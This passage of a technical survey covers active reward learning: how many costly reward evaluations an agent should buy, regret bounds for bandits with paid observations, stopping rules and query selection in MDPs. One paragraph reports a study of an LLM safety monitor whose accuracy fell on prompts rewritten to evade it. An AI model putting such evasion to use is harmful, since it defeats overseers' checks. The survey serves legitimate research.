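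Economists have known about this pattern since 1984, when Radner and Stiglitz pointed out that information need not have diminishing returns and that the first small amount may be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) restores diminishing returns by measuring the amount of information differently, so that a mixture of two experiments always counts as an average of their amounts. For instance, the doctors could toss a coin to decide between the two-test plan and no tests, which would give half the gain with half the expected queries. This measure is little help to an agent that values queries one at a time, since a single query still looks worthless until the agent considers the whole plan.

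*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) warns that the problem is almost guaranteed when a test can only succeed or fail, and compares it to judging a baseball player after one at-bat. As a simple fix, it recommends calculating the value of repeating a test k times, dividing by k, and using the highest average to decide what to do next. In the second column of figures, the average is highest at k = 2, where each result is worth about 4.5 successes. That is well above zero but below the 6 successes that the doctors could justify giving up, because the average leaves out the option of stopping after a failure.

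Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following the one-step rule would gather more information, the best policy would too. An agent that follows the rule may therefore stop too early, but it will never make a query when it should have stopped.

How much one-step reasoning affects decisions depends on how informative each answer is. Heckerman and colleagues found little research on the question, but they cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which one-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. A good diagnostic test can change a doctor's mind by itself, but one patient's recovery or one rating of a lane change is often too little evidence to change a decision.

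The answer also depends heavily on the prior. If the doctors replaced the Beta(5,5) prior with a uniform one and changed nothing else, the first evaluation would be worth 58 successes instead of zero. The two priors differ only by the weight of eight results, which could come from earlier data or an expert's hunch. An overconfident agent will refuse evaluations that could correct it. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* advises experimenters to worry less about guessing the right value than about being honest about their uncertainty.

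### Why standard learning rules never ask

In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent sees the reward of every action it tries, so any rule that makes it try unfamiliar actions also makes it learn about them. In ARL, it can try an action without seeing the reward. Schulze and Evans explain why this makes three common approaches fail.

*Optimism* means adding a bonus to the estimated reward of any action the agent knows little about, then planning as if the inflated estimates were true. Doctors who followed this rule might estimate that the new treatment works 70% of the time and prescribe it. Because they treat that estimate as true, they have no reason to spend £5,000 checking it, so they never lower it and keep prescribing the treatment even if it is useless.

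With *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws a set of success rates at random from its beliefs and acts as if that draw were true. Because it treats the draw as certain, it has no reason to query. This works well in an ordinary bandit problem, where the agent sees each result and updates its beliefs before the next draw. Here it sees no results without querying, so its beliefs never change. With a Beta(5,5) prior and an old treatment at 55%, the agent would give the new treatment to about 38% of patients throughout. Over 1,000 patients, it should expect about 19 fewer successes than if it always used the old treatment. Krueger and colleagues conclude that in a bandit problem an agent should try an arm it believes is inferior only if it also queries the result.

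*Temporal-difference learning*, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, keeps a running estimate of the total reward that follows each action. In ARL, such a learner treats "prescribe the drug and query" and "prescribe the drug without querying" as separate actions, and the first always yields c less reward than the second. A query helps the agent make better decisions later, but the learner's estimates don't depend on what it knows, so they don't credit this benefit to the query. The learner may query a few times while exploring at random, but it learns from each query to avoid the next.

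These methods can still help choose which action to test. In their bandit experiments, Krueger and colleagues used a standard algorithm to select the action and a separate rule to decide whether to ask for feedback.

### Why the exact answer is too expensive

In principle, an agent can find the best policy by treating its own beliefs as part of the state. A query then changes its beliefs just as an action changes its situation, and the agent can work backwards from the last step to find the best choice at every point. Schulze and Evans show that this turns an ARL problem into an ordinary planning problem, in which an action without a query leaves the agent's beliefs about the reward unchanged.

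The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. For success-or-failure outcomes, the agent has to count the successes and failures of each arm. Krueger and colleagues estimate that K arms and n steps produce on the order of n²ᴷ belief states. With two treatments and 200 patients, there are about 1.6 billion. With six arms and 10,000 steps, the size of one of their experiments, there are about 10⁴⁸, which no computer could enumerate.

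The problem is much easier when only one arm is unknown, as in the worked examples. Hay and colleagues show that, for a uniform prior, computing the exact policy takes time that grows only with the square of 1/c, because a higher price c limits how many tests could be worth running.

An agent with several unknown arms can't simplify the problem by scoring each arm separately and testing the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show this with three arms. A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and C has a known value. For A and B, the two values are equally likely, and investigating either arm costs 0.2. If C is worth 0, the agent should investigate A. If C is worth 1 and A and B are unchanged, the agent should investigate B, because it can now fall back on C if B turns out to be worth only 0.25.

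An approximate planner simulates many possible futures and chooses the action that does best on average, but it may query too rarely because a query helps only in futures where the agent uses the answer well. Schulze and Evans tested an established planner of this kind, BAMCP, on two arms with success rates of 20% and 80% and a query cost of 0.5. With 30 steps to go, the best policy queries at the start. BAMCP almost never did, even with 200,000 simulations, and it scored close to an agent that chose at random.

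The planner can get stuck without querying. It estimates distant rewards with a simple learner that improves only when the agent queries, but the agent queries only if the simulations suggest that a query will be worthwhile. An improved version, BAMCP++, also trains the learner inside the simulations, and it came close to the best achievable score when the task had more than 15 steps. At exactly 15 steps, it still estimated a lower value for querying than for not querying after 100,000 simulations. Tucker and colleagues write in their paper's supplement that BAMCP++ needs much more computation than their simpler algorithms, and that its developers had tested it on bandit problems of only up to 40 steps.

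### What the model assumes

The basic ARL model assumes that the agent sees a reward immediately when it queries, that it can query only about the action it is taking, and that every query has the same known cost. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two assumptions as simplifications that future work should relax.

An evaluation is worth less if it arrives late. In the example with 120 patients and a uniform prior, suppose the doctors treat 60 patients before it arrives. The evaluation then helps only the other 60, so its value falls from 10 successes to 5, and a success has to be worth at least £1,000 to justify a £5,000 query.

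Delay also makes asking several questions at once more attractive. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose 200 patients pass through while the doctors wait for each result. If the doctors run the two tests one after the other, the second result arrives in time for only 600 patients, and the expected gain is about 5.5 successes. If they run both tests together, 800 patients can still benefit and the gain is about 7.3, but the doctors always run two tests instead of 1.5 on average. Testing together is better as long as each test costs less than about 3.6 successes.

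The basic model leaves out information that the agent can get before it acts. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) sets separate prices for an audit, which reveals a hidden fact in time to change the current decision, and a verification, which reveals the outcome afterwards and can improve only later attempts. For example, a laboratory test before treatment is an audit, and a follow-up visit is a verification.

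Wang studies tasks in which success depends on a combination of k hidden facts, each of which leaves a faint clue early on. With three facts, each correlated 0.6 with its own clue, the final outcome has a correlation of only 0.22 with the right combination of clues and none with any single clue. With four facts, learning from outcomes alone cost 87 times more than learning with audits. Wang chose these tasks because they are hard to learn from outcomes, so the ratio would be smaller in most other tasks. But it shows how much an agent can lose if it can buy only evaluations of the final outcome.

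If an agent's records contain everything the person can see, the agent could ask about past or hypothetical actions as well as the current one. A passenger can give an opinion on a lane change that the car only considered, but a doctor can't measure whether a patient would have recovered on a drug they never took.

An agent that can ask about an action without taking it can learn that the action is bad without suffering the consequences. Hay and colleagues study this case, in which the cost of a test usually doesn't depend on how good the tested action is. They point out that ordinary bandit algorithms then test unpromising options too rarely, because those algorithms are designed for problems where testing an action means taking it.

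The assumption that c is known matters little when the value of an evaluation is far from its price. If a success is worth £2,000, the first evaluation with 120 patients to follow is worth £20,000, and the doctors should buy it whether it costs £3,000 or £15,000. The assumption that c is constant matters more. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) gives the example of a language model whose short factual answers are cheap for people to check but whose legal arguments and long mathematical derivations need an expert. The agent then has to compare the value of each evaluation with the price of that evaluation.

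The agent also has to consider what it can learn about other actions from one answer. Schur and colleagues note that an agent may not need to query an expensive action at all if similar, cheaper actions reveal enough about it. The best question can therefore be about an action the agent doesn't intend to use, provided that the action is cheap to query and closely related to one the agent might use.

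The price of an evaluation sometimes depends on what the agent has done. *Monitored MDPs* represent whoever or whatever reports the reward as a second system, called the monitor, with its own states and actions. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), the agent tries to maximise the task's rewards, whether or not it sees them, plus a separate monitoring reward, which can be negative to represent a cost. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the monitor always reports the true reward for free.

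*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task and the rewards the supervisor would give stay the same, but the agent can no longer see those rewards. If the agent can call the supervisor back, the time this takes counts against asking. Some rewards may remain invisible whatever the agent does. The paper's algorithm tries to observe them for a while, then assumes the worst about any action whose reward it has never seen. This helps the agent avoid hidden dangers, but it also makes the agent give up any good option that nobody can evaluate.

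## How many evaluations should an agent buy before it stops?

Before starting a trial, doctors want to know how many patients they will have to evaluate in total, and they can't tell this from the value of a single result. For bandit problems, where a choice doesn't affect later options, theorists have worked out how the total number of evaluations should grow with the length of the task and shrink as each evaluation gets more expensive.

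### Query first, then stop for good

If the arms never change, the agent should do all of its querying at the start. Suppose the doctors treat a patient without checking the result. The next day they know only what they knew before, and one fewer patient is left who could benefit from a new result. So if an evaluation wasn't worthwhile the day before, it isn't worthwhile now. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best plan is to query for some number of steps and then never again.

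Tucker and colleagues show that many imperfect agents never query again once they stop. Such an agent decides whether to query by applying a fixed rule to the results it has seen. When it decides not to query, it gets no new results, so the rule gives the same answer at every later step, and an agent that stops too early never recovers.

The argument fails when situations vary. A car that no longer asks about dry roads may have good reason to ask when it first drives on ice. The argument also fails when the arms themselves change, for instance when bacteria become resistant to a drug. Without such changes, the agent only has to choose how many queries to make before it stops.

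### The fixed-number rule

Tucker and colleagues derive this number, n, from the horizon T and the query cost c:

1. Take an ordinary bandit algorithm that loses at most K√n in total over its first n steps if it sees every reward. K is a constant that depends on the algorithm and the number of arms. The average loss per step is then at most K/√n.
2. Suppose the algorithm stops querying after n steps and keeps acting on what it has learned. Assume that its average loss per step afterwards is no higher than before.
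3. Over all T steps, it then loses at most TK/√n by choosing worse arms. It also pays cn for its queries, so its regret is at most cn + TK/√n.
4. The first term rises with n and the second falls. The sum is smallest where the two slopes cancel, at c = TK/(2n^(3/2)).
5. Solving for n gives n = (TK/2c)^(2/3).

The assumption in step 2 holds for Thompson sampling and for UCB, a common optimistic algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible average. It rules out most algorithms that explore for a set period and then commit to one arm.

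The table gives the results for K = 1 and T = 10,000.

| Query cost c | Queries n | Spent on queries | Limit on loss from worse arms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,357 | 136 | 271 | 407 |
| 1 | 292 | 292 | 585 | 877 |
| 8 | 73 | 585 | 1,170 | 1,754 |
| 64 | 18 | 1,170 | 2,339 | 3,509 |

When each query costs eight times as much, the agent buys a quarter as many, and its total cost only doubles. Whatever the price of a query, a third of the total cost comes from queries and two-thirds from bad choices. A task ten times as long justifies only 4.6 times as many queries.

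The rule still works reasonably well when the estimate of c is badly wrong, which is useful because burdens on patients and users are so hard to quantify. If an agent estimates c as 8 when it is really 1, it makes 73 queries and its total rises from 877 to 1,243, an increase of 42%. The opposite mistake is worse, because an agent that estimates c as 1 when it is really 8 makes 292 queries and its total is 67% higher than with the correct value.

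K = 1 is convenient for illustration but far too low for real algorithms. In their two-arm experiments, Tucker and colleagues used a formula that gives K ≈ 37 at this horizon. With c = 1, the agent then makes about 3,200 queries, and its regret is guaranteed to be at most 9,700. This is barely better than the worst possible outcome without queries, since rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent that always chose the worst arm could lose at most 10,000. The formula for n is therefore a better guide to how n should change with c and T than to the value of n itself.

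### Why paying for rewards makes learning slower

Putting the best n back into the bound gives a regret of 3 · c^(1/3) · (TK/2)^(2/3), which grows as c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit problem, regret can grow as slowly as √T. If the task becomes 1,000 times longer, √T grows about 32-fold and T^(2/3) grows 100-fold.

The difference comes from what the agent gives up to tell two similar arms apart. Let Δ be the gap between their average rewards. Detecting it takes on the order of 1/Δ² results, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent loses only Δ each time it tries the worse arm, so it loses about 1/Δ over the whole comparison. If it chooses the wrong arm for the entire task, it loses TΔ. Both losses equal √T when Δ is 1/√T.

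When an agent pays c for each result, comparing two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ costs c/Δ², because it takes 1/Δ² queries and the price of each stays the same however close the arms are. Choosing the worse arm for all T rounds loses TΔ. The two amounts both equal c^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3). With T = 10,000 and c = 1, this worst-case gap is about 0.046. A much larger gap takes fewer queries to detect, and a much smaller one causes little loss if the agent chooses the wrong arm.

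The T^(2/3) rate therefore describes the worst case, in which the gap is the hardest one for that horizon. If the gap is fixed, the number of queries the agent needs grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Tucker and colleagues calculate that an agent needs at most 8 · ln(2T/δ)/Δ² results to distinguish an unknown arm from a known alternative, where δ is the allowed probability of error. With Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, this comes to 339 results for 10,000 steps and 486 for a million.

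### Why no algorithm can beat this rate

Tucker and colleagues also prove that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. They imagine an agent that repeatedly chooses one of k coins to flip, earning 1 for heads and 0 for tails. All the coins are fair except one, chosen at random, which lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. The argument runs as follows:

1. First imagine that every coin is fair. The agent has only T flips to share out, so at least two-thirds of the coins get no more than 3T/k flips on average.
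2. The special coin is one of these neglected coins with probability at least 2/3. A neglected coin gets at most 6T/k flips with probability at least 1/2. The agent therefore flips the special coin at most 6T/k times with probability at least 1/3.
3. Now restore the bias. If the agent sees n results, the probability of any event changes by at most ε√n. The agent still neglects the special coin with probability at least 1/3 − ε√n.
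4. An agent that neglects the special coin loses ε/2 on each of at least T − 6T/k steps.
5. Its regret is therefore at least (1/3 − ε√n) · (ε/2) · (T − 6T/k) + cn.

The proof then sets ε to (c/T)^(1/3). If the agent buys few results, it probably neglects the best coin and loses on the order of εT, which is c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Detecting the bias takes on the order of 1/ε² results, which also cost about c^(1/3) · T^(2/3), so the agent can't avoid both the loss and the expense.

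The proof as written needs more than six coins, and it leaves a wide gap between the constants in the lower and upper bounds. With many coins, T = 10,000 and c = 1, it shows that regret must be at least about 48, while the fixed-number guarantee only limits regret to 877, even with K = 1. Better algorithms could therefore still reduce regret a lot without improving the rate.

### Where the problem sits among others

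Bandits with costly rewards are a case of *partial monitoring*, a general model of decisions with incomplete feedback. In each round, the agent picks an action and the world produces an outcome, which together determine a loss and a signal. The agent sees only the signal. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) proved that almost all such games with two possible outcomes fall into four classes.

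| Class | Best achievable worst-case regret | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is best whatever happens |
| Easy | About √T | Actions that could be best also provide the information |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | The agent learns only from an action that is never best |
| Hopeless | T | No action provides the information |

Two examples show the difference between easy and hard games. An orchard can sell each apple untested or taste it first. It loses 1 if it sells a rotten apple and 1 if it tastes a healthy one, which it then can't sell. Tasting gives information and is also the best action if most of the apples are rotten, so the game is easy. A spam filter can mark an email as spam, mark it as legitimate or ask the user. A wrong guess loses 1, and so does every question. Asking never loses less than guessing, but it is the only way to learn, so the game is hard.

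An agent that pays to observe rewards is in the same position as the filter, because a query always lowers its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues therefore place the problem in the hard class. Researchers have extended the four classes to games with any finite number of outcomes, as *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) recounts.

Even a tiny query cost c puts the problem in the hard class, because c stays the same however close the arms are. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) is therefore slightly misleading when it explains that in a hard game the agent has to pay a heavy price for information. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that the classification considers only how regret grows with the horizon. A service with cheap feedback may never run long enough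 for the "hard" label to matter. If c = 0.001 and K = 1, for example, the fixed-number rule queries at every step of any task shorter than 250,000 steps, just as an ordinary bandit algorithm would.

### Three rules that respond to the results

An agent following the fixed-number rule makes the same number of queries whether the first 50 results are lopsided or evenly split. Researchers have proposed several rules that use the results to decide when to stop.

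The *mind-changing cost heuristic* of Krueger and colleagues compares the cost of changing the agent's mind with what the agent stands to lose by committing now. The agent estimates m, the number of further queries it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the leader. It also estimates R, the total reward it should expect to lose if it commits to the leader immediately. It queries if

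c · m < α · R

where α is a setting that controls how readily it queries. Otherwise it commits to the leader for the rest of the task.

The estimate of m is 2 · ((s + 1) · Δ)², rounded up, where s is the number of results the agent has seen for the trailing arm and Δ is how far that arm's estimated average is behind. (s + 1) · Δ is roughly the number of extra successes that would close the gap. It is squared because a random run of results typically takes about d² steps to drift by d.

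Suppose Δ is 0.1, c is 1, α is 0.1 and 10,000 steps remain. After 20 results for the trailing arm, m is 9, so the agent keeps querying if it expects to lose more than 90 in total by committing, or 0.009 per step. After 100 results with the same gap, m is 205. To keep querying, the agent would have to expect a loss of more than 0.205 per step, about twice the observed gap, so it commits.

Because m counts a whole series of queries, the agent may keep querying even when the next result alone can't change its choice. Krueger and colleagues offer the rule as a heuristic and don't prove how its regret grows.

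Tucker and colleagues' *Worth-it-Width* rule does have such a proof. It starts from the gap at which telling the arms apart costs as much as choosing the wrong one:

w = (8c · ln(2kT/δ)/T)^(1/3)

Here k is the number of arms, and δ is the permitted probability that the agent's confidence intervals are wrong. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates an interval that should contain each arm's true average.
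2. It takes the arm with the highest lower limit as its fallback.
3. It subtracts the fallback's lower limit from each arm's upper limit. This gives the most it could be losing per step by choosing the fallback over that arm.
4. If none of these differences is larger than w, or only the fallback's own is, it commits to the fallback.
5. Otherwise it considers the fallback and the arm with the largest difference, and queries whichever has fewer results.

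With two arms, T = 10,000, c = 1 and δ = 0.5, w is about 0.21, so the agent stops once it is confident that the other arm is at most 21 percentage points better. With a million steps, it would continue until that bound was 5 points. The rule's regret grows as k · c^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The agent can stop much sooner when one arm is clearly better.

The *Delta Max Regret* rule, also from Tucker and colleagues, works with an upper limit on how much the agent could be losing per step. Call this limit Φ. With T − t steps left, the agent queries if

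(T − t) · (Φ now − Φ after one more result) ≥ c

If Φ is K/√n, this becomes the fixed-number rule. With K = 1 and 10,000 steps to go, the 101st result lowers the limit on future losses by about 5, so it is worth buying at c = 1. The 293rd lowers it by almost exactly 1, and the 401st by only 0.6. The general form also lets the agent use a tighter limit that reflects the results it has seen.

Under this rule, the agent looks only one query ahead but still gives a single result some value, because each result narrows its uncertainty and lowers the limit a little, even if it could not change the agent's choice. But a lower limit doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision, so the agent may buy evaluations that make no difference to what it does.

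### Choosing which situations to ask about

The Delta Max Regret rule also works in *contextual* bandits, where the agent sees some information before each choice. On a news site, this could be features of the reader and of each available article. In the linear version, the average reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the agent has to learn the weights.

Tucker and colleagues combine the rule with LinUCB, an optimistic algorithm that tracks which weights are still plausible. They set Φ according to the combination of features the agent is most uncertain about. A query is worth making only if the features of the current reader and article overlap enough with that combination. The agent can check this before it sees the reward, because the width of its uncertainty depends on the features and not on the reward. It no longer has to stop querying for good, since it can skip a familiar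 kind of reader and still query about an unusual one later.

### How the rules perform

Tucker and colleagues compared the rules on two arms with average rewards of 0.5 + Δ/2 and 0.5 − Δ/2. In the main tests, c was 1 and the horizon was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps. The fixed-number rule's results hardly depended on the gap. Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width throughout, and much better when the gap was small.

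Neither Delta Max Regret nor the older mind-changing heuristic was always better. The heuristic committed earlier and was much more likely to choose the wrong arm. It still did well when the arms were similar or the task was short, because a wrong choice then loses little reward. Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps between arms and longer tasks.

The best rule also depends on the cost of each evaluation. In further tests with costs from 0.01 to 100, Tucker and colleagues found that the fixed-number and Worth-it-Width rules had the advantage when the cost was 1 or less, and that the mind-changing heuristic did better at higher costs. The largest possible reward was 1, so the heuristic suits evaluations that cost more than any single success is worth. Medical tests that cost a tenth of what a cure is worth fall in the range that favours the newer rules.

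The heuristic also did best on very short tasks. It outperformed Schulze and Evans's planner, BAMCP++, by doing well on tasks of fewer than about 15 steps, where the planner did no better than chance. The other rules did worse than chance with their usual settings. Delta Max Regret and the fixed-number rule caught up only when Tucker and colleagues raised δ to values that make no sense as probabilities, such as 50 or 250. The usual settings give confidence intervals wide enough to hold throughout a long task, which makes an agent far too cautious in a task of a few dozen steps.

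Krueger and colleagues' own tests lasted 10,000 steps. With a query cost of 2 and six arms (one with a success rate of 70%, one with 50% and four with 40%), the heuristic had slightly lower average regret than an agent with a preset stopping time. It was also much less sensitive to its setting α than that agent was to its stopping time. In a comparison with other algorithms at query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic was never quite the best, but it was more reliable across the two costs.

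Tucker and colleagues also removed parts of the Worth-it-Width rule to see which ones mattered. In the simplest version, the agent followed UCB and queried until one arm's interval was entirely above the other's. This did about as badly as querying forever, because UCB soon stops trying the arm that looks worse, so that arm's interval stays wide and the two never separate. In another version, the agent queried the less-tested arm but did not stop when the possible gap fell below w. This version matched the full rule when the arms were far apart. It did considerably worse when they were close, because the agent kept querying to find the better arm even though the difference hardly mattered.

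The most realistic test used records from Yahoo's front page, where the company had shown articles to visitors at random. Because the articles were random, the records can be replayed to test a new algorithm fairly. Whenever the algorithm picks the article that Yahoo showed, the visitor's recorded response counts as its reward. Each choice was among 20 articles, described by 35 features, and each run lasted 1,000 steps with a query cost of 0.01 or 0.1.

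Delta Max Regret earned as much per step as a regression model given all the data for free. The fixed-number rule improved over time but did poorly because it requested more evaluations than it needed. With c = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the rule queries at every step if K is above about 6, and K was already about 37 in the two-arm example.

An agent that doesn't know the horizon in advance can start with a guess and double it whenever the task runs longer than the guess. On the Yahoo data, this did not worsen the performance of any of the algorithms, and it seemed to help Delta Max Regret in the early steps.

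The Yahoo result is encouraging, but the rewards were clicks, which the company had collected for free, and the query cost existed only in the experiment. The test doesn't account for the possibility that a human assessor would be slower, less consistent and more expensive for some articles than for others.

### When the rewards can change

If the rewards change after an agent has stopped querying for good, its favourite arm could become the worst and it would never find out. Theorists study the extreme version of this problem with *adversarial* rewards, which can follow any pattern, as if an opponent had chosen them. They measure regret against the single arm that does best over the whole sequence.

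This work began with *label-efficient prediction*, a problem that Helmbold and Panizza proposed in 1997. A forecaster guesses each element of a sequence and sees the true value only if it asks. It has a set of predictors and tries to do nearly as well as the best one. In *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) found matching upper and lower bounds on the forecaster's extra error, or regret, for a fixed number of queries. With N predictors and n queries, the regret is on the order of T · √((ln N)/n), a rate that *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) also uses. Like the fixed-number rule's TK/√n, it halves when the number of queries quadruples.

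The forecaster handles changing sequences by querying at random throughout the task. If it queries 5% of the time, it multiplies each error it sees by 20, which makes its estimate of the total error correct on average. An opponent who fixes the sequence in advance can't put the bad rounds where the forecaster won't check, because the opponent can't predict which rounds it will query.

The forecaster needs very few queries if its average regret only has to approach zero eventually. The conference version, *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), proves that a query rate on the order of (ln n)(ln ln n)²/n is enough over n rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 95 queries in a million rounds. But average regret then shrinks very slowly, so an agent that cares about its total reward should usually make more queries.

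Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, brought the price into the objective. In each round, their agent chooses one of N arms and can pay c to see the reward of any arm, including those it didn't choose. Their algorithm's regret is at most on the order of

(cN ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √(T ln N)

and they prove that only the logarithmic factors could be improved. This is the same dependence on c and T that Tucker and colleagues found nine years later for agents that can see only the reward of the arm they chose. The extra freedom helps only where someone can judge an option that the agent didn't take, such as an article that a news site didn't recommend.

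An algorithm that prepares for the worst can waste money when rewards are stable. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) presents a method that handles both cases without advance knowledge of which one applies. The agent gives each arm a probability, favouring those with low estimated losses, and adjusts its rate of exploration as those probabilities change. In the worst case, its regret matches the rate above. If the rewards are random with fixed averages and one arm is best by at least Δ, its regret grows only as (log T)/Δ², apart from factors for the cost and the number of arms.

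*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) extended this to tasks with contexts, such as recommending videos to different users. For K arms and d features, its two algorithms have worst-case regret on the order of (cKd)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. To see why d appears, suppose there are d equally common types of user whose preferences are unrelated. The agent then faces d separate bandit problems of T/d rounds each, and adding up their regret gives this rate.

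When the rewards are stable, the two algorithms have different guarantees. One has regret that grows with log T, but its guarantee becomes very weak if some contexts are rare. Even with ten equally common types of user, the guarantee is at least 100 times worse than the theoretical benchmark. The other algorithm's guarantee doesn't depend on the rarest context, but its regret grows with log³ T, which makes the guarantee about 85 times worse than the benchmark at T = 10,000. Both guarantees assume that the agent knows exactly how often each context occurs, which few real services could claim to know. Baudry and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could achieve log T regret without depending on the rarest context.

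An agent can make fewer queries by adapting to what it sees only if the rewards have some pattern to exploit. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) develop a forecaster that queries far fewer labels when one predictor is clearly the best, but still queries enough in the worst case. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) prove for a related problem that varying the query rate can't improve on the worst-case guarantee of a fixed rate.

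Skalse and colleagues study an agent that must either make a prediction or ask for the correct label in each round, so it never finds out whether its predictions were right. It queries a random fraction T^(−1/3) of the T rounds, and its regret grows as T^(2/3). Each prediction is a set of labels that should contain the right one, and a good agent keeps these sets small. They tested the agent as a safety monitor that sorts prompts for a language model into one safe class and 13 types of risk. Some prompts had been rewritten to slip past a monitor, and the underlying classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on these. The agent asked for labels on about 5% of prompts. Its sets contained the right label about as often as those of a method that saw every label, and they were larger by a surprisingly small amount.

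## Which evaluations matter when actions have lasting effects?

A monitor that classifies prompts can treat each one separately, because its decision on one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next. When an agent driving a car turns into a side street, however, the turn changes the choices it will have for the rest of the journey. The agent therefore has to decide which parts of the journey to ask a human to evaluate, as well as how many evaluations to request.

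### Rewards that come with every route

Schulze and Evans use two small MDPs to show how much the layout of a task affects which evaluations matter. In *Late Fork*, the agent moves through a fixed sequence of states and chooses between two actions only at the end. In *Early Fork*, it makes its only choice at the start, and each branch then follows a fixed sequence. The agent knows the layout but not the rewards, and it repeats the task over many runs, called *episodes*.

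Suppose a car follows one road for four stretches and then picks car park A or car park B. The returns are

G(A) = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r_A

G(B) = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r_B

and the difference between them is r_A − r_B. The rewards for the four stretches cancel out, so paying to see them can't improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues call such states and actions *unavoidable*, and give the example of the starting position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game.

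In Early Fork, no rewards cancel out when the agent compares roads. If the car chooses between two roads of five stretches each, all ten rewards affect which road is better. The agent also needs more ratings of each stretch, because the errors add up. If the ratings are equally noisy and independent, the agent needs 50 ratings of each stretch, or 250 for the road, to estimate the road's total reward as precisely as ten ratings would estimate the reward for a single stretch. A person who can score the whole road at once may avoid much of this work. That score wouldn't show which stretch was bad, but the agent doesn't need to know, because the car can't turn off along the way.

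Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to what to ask about. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that requests feedback after each episode on the states and actions it is most uncertain about. If an agent in Late Fork is equally uncertain about every reward, this approach gives it no reason to ask about the two car parks rather than the road that leads to them.

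### Which states are worth labelling

Most tasks involve many decisions, and actions don't always have the intended effect. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied which rewards help most when an agent already has a record of many attempts at a task but can get reward labels for only some of the states. The agent fills in each missing reward with zero or the lowest possible value, then learns a policy.

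On small tasks, they could search for the best set of states to label. These sets included states along the best route, often starting with the goal. If actions could misfire, the sets also included states near that route, which helped the agent recover after a wrong turn. Traps and other states with penalties were included even when the budget was small, partly because the agent assumes that unlabelled states have zero reward, which makes an unlabelled trap look harmless.

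The best set of states to label is hard to find because there are more than 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25 states from 50. Chaudhari and colleagues came close to the best result by adding one state at a time, each time choosing the one that improved the final policy most. But this method requires an evaluator who can say how good each trial policy is, and the agent is trying to use fewer evaluations.

Simpler rules need no evaluator, but none of them worked best everywhere. In CliffWalk, where falling off a cliff brings a large penalty, an agent with 30% of the states labelled had an average return of −93 when it chose states that its latest policy tended to visit, and −1,275 when it chose states at random. In TwoRooms, choosing at random gave an average return of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for choosing states that appeared often in the record. The agent has to pass through a bottleneck between the rooms,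 and the recorded journeys rarely went there.

### Learning the layout first

An agent can work out which states are unavoidable only if it knows where its actions lead. It can learn this without queries, because it sees the next state whether or not it asks to see the reward. Krueger and colleagues note that in some tasks the best agent learns where its actions lead before it learns anything about rewards.

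Suppose a car is new to a town with 20 streets, and each street needs ten ratings at a cost of 0.5 each. Rating every street costs 100. If the car first explores without asking for ratings and finds that its possible routes differ in only six streets, it needs ratings for only those six, which cost 30. Exploring first is worthwhile if it loses less than 70 in reward.

### A query budget for each action

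Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that gives every action in every state its own number of queries:

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c

Here E is the number of episodes left, c is the query cost and k controls how readily the agent asks. VOI, the value of information, is the average amount the agent would gain per episode from knowing the exact reward for action a in state s. The agent estimates it by comparing a policy that uses this knowledge with one that doesn't, in MDPs that fit its current beliefs.

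In the "greedy" version, the agent compares what it would do now with what it would do if it also knew this one reward. In the "omniscient" version, it compares what it would do if it knew every reward with what it would do if it knew every reward except this one. The greedy version can undervalue a reward that matters only in combination with others, such as the reward for one stretch of a long road.

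If an agent will receive a reward whatever it does, learning the value of that reward wouldn't change its policy, so the value of information (VOI) is zero and the agent never asks about it. With 4,096 episodes left, k = 1 and a VOI of 0.01 per episode, the agent may make 41 queries if each costs 1, or 4 if each costs 10.

Setting k = 1 is generous because it makes c · N equal to E · VOI. An agent that used its full budget would incur a total query cost equal to the value of perfect knowledge, but would get only a limited number of noisy observations. The rule also leaves out the cost of travelling to a state to ask about it, which Krueger and colleagues say future versions should include.

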